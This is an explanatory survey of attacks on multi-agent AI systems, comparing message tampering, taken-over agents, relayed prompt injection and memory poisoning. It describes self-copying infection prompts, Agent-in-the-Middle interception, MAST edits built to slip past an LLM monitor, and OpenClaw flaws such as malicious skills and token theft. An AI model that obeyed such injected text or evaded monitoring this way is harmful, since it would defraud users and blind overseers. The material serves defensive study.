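# Are multi-agent AI systems attacked through their messages or through their agents?

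## How agents communicate and where an attack can enter

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs, called agents, that divide a task and exchange text to complete it. Each agent is a language model that can take actions with tools, such as reading mail or running code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, an agent reads something, acts, and reads the result before acting again, so a hostile sentence it reads at one step can affect everything it does afterwards.

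An attacker can alter the messages that agents send one another, take over one of the agents, or plant hostile text where an honest agent will read it and pass it on. Security researchers disagree about whether the main weakness is the messages, the individual agents, or the way builders put the agents together. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and part arises because researchers focus on different stages of the same attack.

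### Agents, orchestrators and shared memory

Many systems have a central agent, the orchestrator, that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents (its sub-agents) and combines their results. In the programming tool Claude Code, for example, when the main agent needs to understand a body of code before planning a change, it delegates the reading to a sub-agent that can open files but not write or edit them, according to Anthropic's documentation. What the sub-agent finds while exploring stays in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), and the main agent works from the sub-agent's report.

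*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, calls this arrangement hierarchical. It also describes pipelines, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input; groups of peers that debate or check each other's work; and networks whose connections change during the task.

Agents can also communicate without addressing each other, by reading and writing a shared memory such as a database, a notes file or a store of documents. Baek and colleagues point out that a false entry there can mislead agents that never read the hostile text it came from. A message can also be a memory entry. In the four-agent pipeline that Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built for *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, the agents exchange everything through one shared data object, where each agent looks up what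 the previous one wrote.

### What MCP and A2A do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts. The host is the application that coordinates the model. Servers offer things the model can use, such as files or a database, and the host creates a separate client to connect to each server. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see the full conversation or other servers. The host enforces these limits. When it announced a new version in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads across its main developer kits.

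Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for linking agents to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An Agent Card describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with a number and a status. A message can hold text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the agent receiving a task as opaque. The agent that delegates the work can see the other agent's card and the task's number and progress, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so it cannot directly see whether an attacker has compromised them.

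Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the two standards with the example of a restaurant. The manager's agent reads the stock list through MCP, then uses A2A to request prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents.

### Transport and content

Every message has a transport, the technical route it takes, and a content, the text it carries. Engineers can encrypt and authenticate the transport. The receiving model may treat the content as information or as an order. A2A relies on existing web security for its transport. Jones and Blount write that in production it runs over HTTPS or TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, and that an agent can sign its Agent Card so that others can check that nobody has changed it. These protections don't ensure that the text of a message is true or that the receiver ought to do what it asks.

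The word "channel" obscures this difference because researchers use it for both the connection between agents and the content of their messages. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses it for the connection, describing unprotected communication channels in relation to an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which someone eavesdrops on agents and inserts instructions. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary coordination becomes an "attack channel" when one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others. In this case the term refers to the content of the messages, and the connection itself may not be compromised.

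In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) write that message tampering in older distributed systems was a problem of protocol integrity, whereas an injected message among language-model agents works through its meaning, making a malicious instruction look like a legitimate task. They add that agents often rely on conversational context and role descriptions to identify who is speaking, and an attacker can fake both.

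### Why a model can take data for an order

An ordinary program can keep its instructions separate from its data. In SQL, the standard database query language, a programmer can mark a customer's name as a parameter, and the database engine will then never run it as a command, even if the customer typed one. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email.

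David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. This is prompt injection, an attack that puts hostile instructions in text that a model reads. It is indirect when the text comes from an outside source, such as a web page or an email.

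Sending commands and data through the same channel was a security problem before AI. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. A redesign that moved the control signals to a separate path fixed this and became standard in the 1980s. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating commands from data inside a model's context window as an open research problem that may have no solution, and calls most current methods best-effort heuristics.

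Developers use tags to mark which parts of a model's input are the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of a tool, and the model is meant to prioritize them in that order. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, on identical web text inside different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with an open model, gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probes identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent. The average was 83 percent without any tags and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as user text, so the style of the passages had overridden their label.

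Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that 2 percent succeeded when the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70 percent when they measured the most.

Labels still have some effect on which instructions a model follows, and so does layout. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models sets of conflicting instructions, for instance about how to capitalise the names of data fields, and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When the gpt-oss models acted, they mostly followed a policy in the developer's message, while the Qwen models mostly followed later lines. When two conflicting lines were in one message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, but only 23 to 63 percent when each line had its own message.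 At most 3 percent of replies to a conflicting pair mentioned the conflict or hedged.

That study included no attacks and did not test the leading commercial models. But its results suggest that even a message break can determine which text a model follows, and an orchestrator constantly places sub-agents' reports next to its own instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) fairly concludes that labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

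### One invoice, four routes to the same fraud

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The mail agent reads the accounts inbox and sends the orchestrator a short summary of each invoice. The orchestrator decides whether the invoice is due and instructs the payments agent, the only one of the three with access to the bank. All three can consult their shared memory, a file that lists each supplier's bank account. The payments agent uses the account in the file unless the orchestrator's instruction names another.

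On a normal day, Harlow Packaging emails an invoice for €18,400. The mail agent reports the invoice number, the amount and "usual account" to the orchestrator, which approves the payment, and the payments agent pays Harlow. An attacker can try to steal the €18,400 in several ways.

One way to attack the system is to tamper with a message. The attacker gains access to the queue that carries text from the mail agent to the orchestrator and replaces "usual account" with another account number, so the orchestrator receives a false message even though the mail agent wrote a correct one. Baek and colleagues note that an attacker in this position can also replay a message, suppress it or deliver it selectively.

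An attacker who has taken over the mail agent does not need to tamper with the queue. With stolen credentials, or by rewriting the agent's standing instructions, the attacker makes it report a new account for Harlow. The message is genuine in every technical respect, because the mail agent did send it and nothing changed on the way.

The attacker can also email the company. An email that looks like Harlow's invoice contains a line in white type on a white background, saying that Harlow has changed banks, that the finance director has approved the change, and that payment should go to the account below. The attacker has not altered the mail agent's code, instructions or credentials, but the agent includes the line in its summary. The orchestrator then receives the attacker's instruction in a genuine message from a known agent, and nothing in the message shows that the instruction came from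 a stranger's email.

An attacker can also use the supplier file, though this takes longer. Suppose suppliers can update their details through a web form that writes straight into the file. The attacker enters a new account number for Harlow and waits. Three weeks later a real invoice arrives. The mail agent summarises it correctly, the orchestrator approves it, and the payments agent looks up Harlow's account in the file and pays the attacker, all without any agent sending another a false or altered message.

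Real attacks can combine these routes. Baek and colleagues, for example, describe shared-memory contamination in which a taken-over agent may write the false entry into the file. The relayed instruction also makes it less clear what counts as a taken-over agent. If the mail agent merely repeats the hidden line in its summary, it has arguably done its job. If it obeys the line, say by leaving out the suspicious sender's address, some researchers would already call it compromised. It is more useful to call an agent taken over only when an attacker controls its instructions, code or credentials, which excludes a mail agent that has only read a bad email.

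### Entry, spread and harm

Each attack route has a point of entry, a way of spreading between agents, and a point of harm, which is the agent that does the damage.

| Route | Point of entry | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered message | The queue between the mail agent and the orchestrator | The altered summary, then the orchestrator's instruction | Payments agent |
| Taken-over agent | The mail agent's instructions, code or credentials | A genuine message with false content, then the orchestrator's instruction | Payments agent |
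| Relayed instruction | An email from outside | The mail agent's honest summary, then the orchestrator's instruction | Payments agent |
| Falsified memory entry | The supplier file | The payments agent's own lookup | Payments agent |

In all four cases, the payments agent does the harm while working exactly as its builders intended. Someone who classifies the attacks by where the harm occurs will therefore answer "agent", meaning the one with access to the bank. Someone who classifies them by how they spread will answer "message" in three of the four cases. Classifying them by entry point produces no most common answer, because the attacks enter through a message, an agent, an outside email and a database. We can't infer from four invented cases how often real attackers use each route, but the cases show that two people can agree on every detail of a fraud and still answer "message or agent?"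 differently.

Published classifications differ in this way. Jing and colleagues sort papers by the boundary where isolation first breaks, so they count attacks by point of entry. Hossain and colleagues also sort by where an attack originates. Of their 85 papers, 56 deal with the inputs an agent takes in and 24 with its interactions with other agents, memory and outside systems. The fraudulent Harlow email would count as an input attack under that rule, although it reaches the bank through messages between agents. Baek and colleagues separately record the affected part of the system, the boundary and the violated security property, but not the order of events. They place shared-memory contamination at the boundary between agents, so the falsified supplier entry could count as an attack between agents even though no message carried it.

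OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, lists memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents separately in its top ten for agentic applications. Microsoft's summary of the list ties insecure communication to weak authentication or integrity checks. That description covers tampered messages but not relayed instructions, which arrive in authentic, unaltered messages.

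The same trials can give opposite results depending on where an attack's success is measured. Safin and colleagues built a pipeline in which a Validator reviews proposed actions and an Executor carries them out on a database of emails. They ran 24 unsafe tasks three times each and recorded how often the attack bypassed the Validator's review and how often the unsafe action went through. Both rates were 100 percent without a separate permission check. With a check in front of the Executor, the attack still bypassed the Validator every time, but no unsafe actions went through.

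Both numbers are unsurprising, because the researchers had replaced the Validator with a routine that always forges an approval, and the check at first drew on the same labels that graded the tasks. However, a separately written list of permitted actions also gave zero. The trials do show that a compromised agent and a harmful action are separate events, which an experiment has to count separately. Safin and colleagues call this attack memory poisoning, but by the test of control it is a taken-over agent.

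### Two places for a defence

A perimeter defence is a control at the system's edge, such as a filter on incoming mail or a gateway for outside connections. It does not check what is already inside. Once the Harlow email passes the filter, the three agents exchange text about it without further checks.

Per-message verification checks each message that agents inside the system send one another. A check can cover who sent the message, whether the text was altered, whether the sender has the authority to make the request, where the information came from, or the content itself. A digital signature can help with the first two. With a provenance record, which shows where a piece of data came from and which agents handled it, the orchestrator could see that Harlow's new account number originated in an outside email.

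## The view that messages are the weak point

Agents that divide a task depend on each other for most of what they know about it. In the Harlow example, the orchestrator sees only the mail agent's summary of the invoice, and the payments agent sees only the orchestrator's instruction. An attacker who controls the text that one agent receives can therefore influence what that agent writes to the next one, and eventually what the agent with access to the bank does. Jing and colleagues write that a message can also be "a carrier of control". Researchers who see messages as the main weakness start from this risk.

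Those who hold this view add that agents rarely check the messages they receive. According to Hossain and colleagues, communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), which predates version 1.0 of A2A, notes that the A2A standard did not require agents to sign each message. An intermediary relaying a session could change a booking price or payment details without setting off any alert, even with TLS in place. According to *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026), intermediaries get into that position because companies often connect agents through outside gateways or message brokers, which routinely decrypt the traffic and so have access to every message in plain text.

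Many systems also recognise an agent only by its place in the workflow. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, examined 147 recorded runs of agent systems that were not under attack. In 45 runs, agents repeated a failed tool call without checking that it reached the same endpoint as before. An attacker who answered the repeated call would have passed for the legitimate party.

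Finally, an attacker who alters messages leaves every agent intact. A defender can find a taken-over agent by inspecting its instructions, and can filter hostile text as it arrives from outside. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measure helps much against someone who changes only what agents send each other. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that communication is the most promising target because safety training and newer defences have made direct attacks on agents less effective.

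### Prompts that copy themselves

Lee and Tiwari (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Prompt Infection*. They hid a prompt in an email, PDF or web page. It instructed the first agent that read it to drop its task, carry out a different one and repeat the whole prompt in its output, so that the next agent would read it too. The prompt also had a field for collecting data along the way. In the data-theft test, only the reader agent opened the hostile document. A database agent then added personal records to the prompt, and a coding agent wrote the code to send those records to the attacker.

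Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that case, a simpler prompt that asked the first agent to pass on one instruction often failed to get past the second agent. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the self-copying prompt reached all 10 agents in a small town in about five turns, and all 50 in a larger one in about eleven. It spread partly because it instructed the model that scored the agents' memories to give the prompt the top score. Without that instruction, the agents soon stopped recalling the prompt and the infection died out.

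GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo but not safer overall. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was often because the model had ignored the attacker's prompt, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled it or did nothing. But an infected GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's task more accurately.

To start this attack, the attacker needs only to get a document in front of one agent. The attack then spreads through messages, which makes it a relayed instruction in the terms of the Harlow example. One of Lee and Tiwari's defences put the sending agent's name in front of each reply. On its own, this lowered the success rate by only 5 percent, which is unsurprising because the infected message really did come from the named agent. Combined with a special symbol to mark text written by agents, it stopped every attack they tried.

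### An attacker between two agents

He and colleagues studied actual interception with their Agent-in-the-Middle attack. The attacker can read and replace messages sent to one victim agent and knows the group's task. The attacker doesn't know how the agents are connected or which models they use, and has no access to the other agents, the messages between them, or any tools and databases.

A separate language model writes the attacker's text. At each exchange it receives the intercepted messages, its own previous instruction and the malicious goal. It assesses how well the last instruction worked and writes a new one for the victim. The attacker tampers only with messages to the victim, which follows the instruction and relays it to the rest of the group in genuine messages.

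The experiments used four communication structures:

- In a chain, three agents pass work in one direction and the last one answers.
- In a tree, two pairs of agents each discuss the task and report to a parent, and the two parents settle the answer.
- In a complete structure, three agents can all talk to each other.
- In a random structure, four agents get new connections for each task.

In the complete and random structures, a separate model read the discussion and decided the answer. GPT-4o ran all the agents, including the attacker's, except in tests that varied the model. By default the victim was the second agent, or one of the lower agents in the tree.

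He and colleagues gave the attacker two kinds of goal. The first was to change the group's output in a specific way. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the attacker had to make the group shift its answer by four letters, so that A became E. On programming problems, the attacker had to make the group add a function called "safety_check" that recorded the names of the files and folders in the computer's user directory. The second goal was denial of service, which meant making the group refuse to help at all.

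Across two software frameworks for building such groups, AutoGen and Camel, the attack succeeded in 40.7 to 99.3 percent of attempts. Attempts to cause a refusal succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in 23 of 32 combinations of task, structure and framework. Attempts to insert the extra function succeeded at least 73.1 percent of the time. He and colleagues suggest that other agents accepted the function because it did not interfere with the program they had been asked to write. A changed answer is easier to notice, and the success rate of attempts to cause one varied greatly with the group's structure.

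He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable, because a message altered early affects every later agent and the agents don't discuss it. A later replication by Lun and colleagues casts doubt on this as a general rule. They rebuilt the attack from its published description, since no official code was available, and ran it on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The table compares the two sets of results for changed multiple-choice answers in AutoGen. The original results cover biology questions, and the replication covers science and mathematics more broadly.

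| Structure | GPT-4o agents, 2025 (success, %) | Gemma-4-31B agents, 2026 (success, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1 | 20.1 |
| Tree | 40.7 | 57.9 |
| Complete | 43.9 | 83.7 |
| Random | 51.5 | 78.2 |

The chain went from the weakest structure to the strongest. In Camel, however, Lun and colleagues again found the chain by far the weakest, at 89.8 percent, against 1.4 percent for the tree. They conclude that a designer cannot infer a group's robustness from its structure, and they treat their absolute figures as only indicative because they had to rebuild the attack. The models, questions and prompts all differed between the two studies, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

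The attack's success also depends on the victim's position. In the AutoGen biology tests by He and colleagues, the success rate in the tree rose from 40.7 to 67.4 percent when the attacker intercepted a parent's messages instead of a lower agent's. In the complete structure, it rose from 43.9 to 95.3 percent when the victim was the third agent to speak rather than the second. This is probably because an agent near the end has more influence on the final answer, and the others have less opportunity to correct it. In the Harlow example, this would make the orchestrator's instruction to the payments agent the most valuable message to intercept.

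### Why MetaGPT failed and ChatDev partly held

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies, again trying to insert the file-listing function into the finished program. In one of them, MetaGPT, agents with job titles such as product manager, architect and engineer work in sequence. The attack succeeded in 75.7 to 100 percent of attempts, whichever of four roles it targeted. Success rates were at least 90.4 percent even when the target was the product manager, which writes no code. The researchers attribute this to MetaGPT's chain-like design and its lack of monitoring or correction. A quality-assurance agent tests the code at the end but cannot change it.

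The results were different for ChatDev, where the attack failed every time the attacker intercepted messages to the chief executive or chief product officer agent. It succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 percent of attempts when the victim was the chief technology officer or programmer agent.

The difference comes from what each role may discuss. ChatDev divides a project into phases and fixes the goal and output of each one. In the first phase, agents may only decide what form the product should take, so a demand for extra code doesn't fit the answer they must give. The technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, where the other agents expect them to add new functions.

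This is good evidence that access to a message doesn't guarantee influence over the system. The attacker had the same power over the chief executive's incoming messages as over the programmer's, but restricting what the chief executive could produce was enough to stop the attack. He and colleagues point out that such restrictions would not suit open-ended work, such as scientific debate, where the designers cannot specify the form of a good answer in advance.

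### Small edits that a monitor misses

Agent-in-the-Middle is conspicuous because its messages contain open arguments for something odd. Yan and colleagues set out to make tampering hard to notice. Their attacker controls some of the links between agents, can replace messages on them, and watches the system over many rounds, but cannot alter the agents. A language model monitors every message, checking whether it fits the sender, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it contains anything malicious or abnormal.

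Their method, MAST, first trains a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) to plan the attack. The model picks a harmful goal suited to the task and divides it into steps. To find good steps, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones further. They then trained the planner to prefer the steps the search rated higher. Three rounds of training took about four and a half hours on four graphics processors.

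The attacker then rewrites intercepted messages, guided by the planner's steps. A request to disable input checks might become a request to relax them during a test. Each rewrite must stay close to the original on two measures of similarity, one for the main parts of its meaning and one for the whole text. The planner can also leave a round unchanged. In one physics problem, it changed some quantities in the first two rounds and did nothing in the third, when the agents were already heading for a wrong answer that they all accepted.

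Yan and colleagues compared MAST with earlier attacks on groups of agents running Llama-3.1-70B. They tested three group structures on six kinds of task, including programming, research and exam questions. The ranges below cover all 18 combinations. A higher stealthiness score means the monitor rated the messages as less suspicious.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success (%) | Stealthiness (%) |
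|---|---|---|---|
| Debate-Attack | A malicious agent inside the group | 22.6–62.6 | 40.3–69.8 |
| AutoInject | A message containing a planted error | 16.6–36.5 | 61.7–76.9 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, specific change | Intercepted messages | 47.6–81.8 | 29.6–48.5 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | Intercepted messages | 62.2–84.6 | 12.1–31.9 |
| MAST | Intercepted messages | 71.8–95.3 | 67.5–82.6 |

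The attack that used a malicious agent did much worse than MAST, but the comparison isn't fair, so it doesn't give the paper's title much support. MAST chose its own goal for each task, which meant it could choose an easy one, and an attempt counted as a success if that goal appeared in the final output. The other attacks had goals or methods fixed in advance. The malicious agent also had no training comparable to MAST's, and Yan and colleagues had to extend that attack to tasks it was not designed for.

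Two other results suggest that the attacker's skill explains much of the gap. The malicious agent beat AutoInject, which also works through messages, in 16 of the 18 combinations. MAST's average success rate, which ranged from 74.6 to 90.2 percent across the benchmarks, fell to between 31.9 and 36.3 percent when the researchers removed its training but kept its access to the messages. That is about as well as the malicious agent did in many of the tests. The study did not test an equally well-trained malicious agent, which would be the natural comparison.

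The stealthiness results are stronger evidence for the message view, because a receiver can't detect a plausible false number just by reading the message carefully. If Harlow's account number changes on the way to the orchestrator, the new number looks as ordinary as the old one. The orchestrator would need other evidence, such as a signature or a second source, to detect the fraud.

### What the experiments assume

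Both tampering studies assume that the attacker can intercept messages. They measure the effects of tampering but not how hard it is to gain that access. He and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to decentralised systems, whose agents run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly run as ordinary programs, whose agents communicate through function calls or between processes on the same system. There is often no network connection to tap. Someone who can rewrite a function call inside a running program can probably rewrite the agents as well, in which case the distinction between attacking messages and attacking agents matters little in practice.

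The assumption is more realistic where agents from different companies communicate through a gateway. An attacker who compromises the gateway can read and change messages without access to the agents. A 95 percent success rate in the laboratory then means that interception would be very damaging, but it doesn't measure how common interception is.

The Agent-in-the-Middle study also lacks a comparison with attacks on agents. He and colleagues report only their own attack because, they say, no benchmark for communication attacks existed. In *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues distinguish failures that depend on interaction between agents from single-agent weaknesses reproduced in a group. An experimenter can tell them apart by removing the interaction and checking whether the effect remains. If a single GPT-4o agent would add the file-listing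 function when given the same instruction, part of the Agent-in-the-Middle result is ordinary prompt injection. Direct comparisons do not always find messages to be the weaker point. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), changing an agent's role prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than changing its messages did.

He and colleagues' own tests of persuasion show how much an attack's success depends on the receiver. They wrote three versions of the attacker's prompt for the biology questions, all of which presented the change of letters as "encryption". In the mildest, the attacker posed as a security-conscious colleague, and in the strongest, as the product manager, who cited legal requirements and warned that the platform would reject unencrypted answers. In AutoGen's complete structure, success rose from 13.6 percent with the mildest version to 30.3 percent with the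 middle one and 43.9 percent with the strongest. In the tree structure, it rose from 19.5 to 27.1 and then 40.7 percent.

Only the wording changed between attempts, while the attacker's access stayed the same, so much of the success came from the victim's willingness to believe a stranger who claimed authority. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can outweigh the label on it. Defenders of the message view can reply that agents have to trust their colleagues to be useful, and that this trust is what makes messages dangerous. That reply is reasonable for MAST's quiet edits but less convincing for Agent-in-the-Middle, where a more sceptical agent could have doubted the reasons it was given for encrypting exam answers.

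### Newer models and newer kinds of message

Stronger models reduce the success of these attacks somewhat. When Yan and colleagues replaced the Llama agents with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAST's success rate fell from 71.8–94.4 percent to 63.1–86.3 percent. Lun and colleagues intercepted messages in MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro and still succeeded on 90 percent of one set of programming problems and 100 percent of another. Like the original researchers, they framed the attacker's text as an order from a higher authority. They also had to copy the format of the original messages, because cruder attacks often failed by crashing the software that read them.

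Bappy and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in the same ten-agent pipeline and tried four types of attack, from hostile web pages to impostor agents. The attacks succeeded 61 to 86 percent of the time, and the success rate for each type differed by at most 11 percentage points between models. The pipeline recovered from at most 22 percent of successful attacks. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the unchecked handovers between agents and not in the model. But their measure of success favours that conclusion. A hostile web page counted as successful if its text passed through at least two handovers without being flagged, even if it did no harm. The choice of model did affect final accuracy, which fell least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most with GPT-5-mini.

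In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) found much more resistance. They planted instructions in tool results and shared memory and checked whether a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. None of these attacks succeeded on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, even without added defences. In the main comparison, the two Claude models resisted all 90 attacks themselves, while on GPT-5 the cloud provider's filter caught 54 of the 90. A check on messages from the planning agent to the working agents had little to block.

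These results don't contradict the interception studies. Recent models have become good at ignoring crude orders in a document, but recognizing a forged message that looks like a colleague's normal work is a different problem. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues also did not give their attacker control of the connections. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so how well those models would resist a skilled interceptor is unknown.

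Some developers are replacing text messages with stored intermediate results, which are harder to inspect. A model saves these results as it processes text so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. One agent can pass them to another, and a small program called a mapper translates between the two models. This saves computing time, but the receiving agent then works from text it has never processed itself.

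In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When it read the hostile text itself, it followed 0.4 percent of the planted instructions. When a smaller model read the text and passed on its internal results, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed about 30 percent with the standard mappers and 44.2 percent with the worst one. The attacker did not intercept anything or take over either model. The handover bypassed the receiving model's training, and Baser and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as robust as the agent that reads the outside content.

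## The view that individual agents are the weak point

Baser and colleagues concluded that a group of agents is only as robust as the one that reads outside content. If so, that agent is the natural place to look for the weakness. On this view, attackers get into a system through a single agent's tools, code, memory or credentials, or through the content it reads, and a hostile message from another agent does harm only if the receiver obeys it.

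If the payments agent in the Harlow example could pay only the account in the supplier file, three of the four frauds would fail, even if the company secured none of its messages. The tampered message, the taken-over mail agent and the relayed instruction all depend on getting a new account number into the orchestrator's instruction. The fourth fraud, falsifying the supplier file, would still work, and it attacks the payments agent's own source of information.

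On this view, an attack between agents also looks like ordinary prompt injection with an extra step. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four programs for running AI agents and found that the tools in each share one context, so an instruction hidden in a web page can end up in a shell command even with only one agent. Giving the browsing to one agent and the commands to another adds a handover, but the fault in both designs is that a model treats data as an instruction.

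Some attackers can break in without fooling a model. The German web host Mittwald offered its customers an MCP server that let their AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which show a website that a user has already logged in. The attacker then compromised 56 customer projects, according to the security engineer Marc David (2026) in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*.

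### What 470 OpenClaw advisories describe

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model run commands, edit files and browse the web on its owner's computer, and answer messages on services such as Telegram and Slack. It appeared in November 2025 under another name and became popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. By 15 April, security researchers had filed 470 advisories (notices of a security flaw). In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted these advisories by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation takes place. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the mistaken assumption behind the flaw.

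| Part of the system | What it does | Advisories | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may command them | 121 | 25.7 |
| Channel input | Receives messages from services such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3 |
| Execution policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into tool calls | 69 | 14.7 |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sandbox | 39 | 8.3 |
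| Plugins and skills | Installs extensions by third parties | 28 | 6.0 |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3 |
| Host operating system | Runs the commands | 3 | 0.6 |
| Model provider interface | Sends prompts to the model | 2 | 0.4 |
| Communication between agents | Carries prompts from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2 |

OpenClaw uses "channel" in yet another sense, to mean a messaging service through which people reach the agent. The 119 advisories on channel input are therefore about input that reaches the agent through these services, not about communication between agents.

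Many of these flaws are simple. For example, OpenClaw lets an agent's owner list the people allowed to give it orders. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, each user has a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either. If the owner had listed "alice", anyone could command the agent by changing their display name to "alice". Developers repeated this mistake on one messaging service after another, and it accounted for 13 of the 35 advisories on channel input in an early snapshot of the data.

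Other flaws were dangerous in combination. One of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address without checking it. An attacker who could influence the tool call, for instance through a hostile document, could make OpenClaw connect to the attacker's server, and OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected. With that token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway and use a command to rewrite the list of approved programs. The agent would then run the attacker's program with full rights on the owner's computer. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that no single checkpoint in OpenClaw covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command.

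Attackers also put malicious text in what the agent reads. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions that OpenClaw loads into the model's context, where they have the same standing as the owner's instructions. One skill on the public registry was presented as a source of Yahoo Finance data but had no such function. Its text said users first had to install a helper program, which was malware, and the agent passed this on as an ordinary setup step. The attacker didn't have to get past OpenClaw's rules on commands, because the user ran the program.

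Only one of the 470 advisories concerns communication between agents, which is weaker support for the agent view than it seems. OpenClaw is chiefly a personal assistant, so researchers probably had little communication between agents to examine, and Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low number to this part being new, not to an absence of risk. The distribution also depends on where researchers look. Execution policy was the largest category in the early snapshot of 190 advisories, at 24.2 percent, but its share fell to 16.4 percent as researchers turned to other parts.

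The numbers also support only the version of the agent view that places the weakness in the software around the model. Most of the advisories describe ordinary programming errors in that software, and only 11 concern the text that the model reads. This may be partly because a developer can fix a faulty list of senders but can't patch a model to stop it being misled by a web page, so prompt injection is less likely to end up in an advisory. The gateway and the channel input, which both handle messages, account for just over half of the total. Someone could cite this in support of the message view, but those messages come from people, outside services and the parts of one agent's own software, not from other agents.

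### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. They argue that the software around a model has to stay secure when someone manipulates the model, just as an operating system has to stay secure when a user falls for a trick. They therefore treat the model as untrustworthy from the start and test what the surrounding software prevents.

They chose OpenClaw and three alternatives. IronClaw is a rewrite with security as its main goal, and it runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, with a core of fewer than 6,000 lines. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unchanged OpenClaw inside a restricted container and filters its network connections.

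The attacker was either someone with permission to message the agent or the maker of a malicious skill, and never had direct access to the computer. The 16 attacks included reading another user's conversations, stealing credentials, rewriting the agent's configuration, sending messages to outsiders and altering the logs. Each test started from the same saved state of a virtual machine. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on the agent's description of what it did. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

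| Agent | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |

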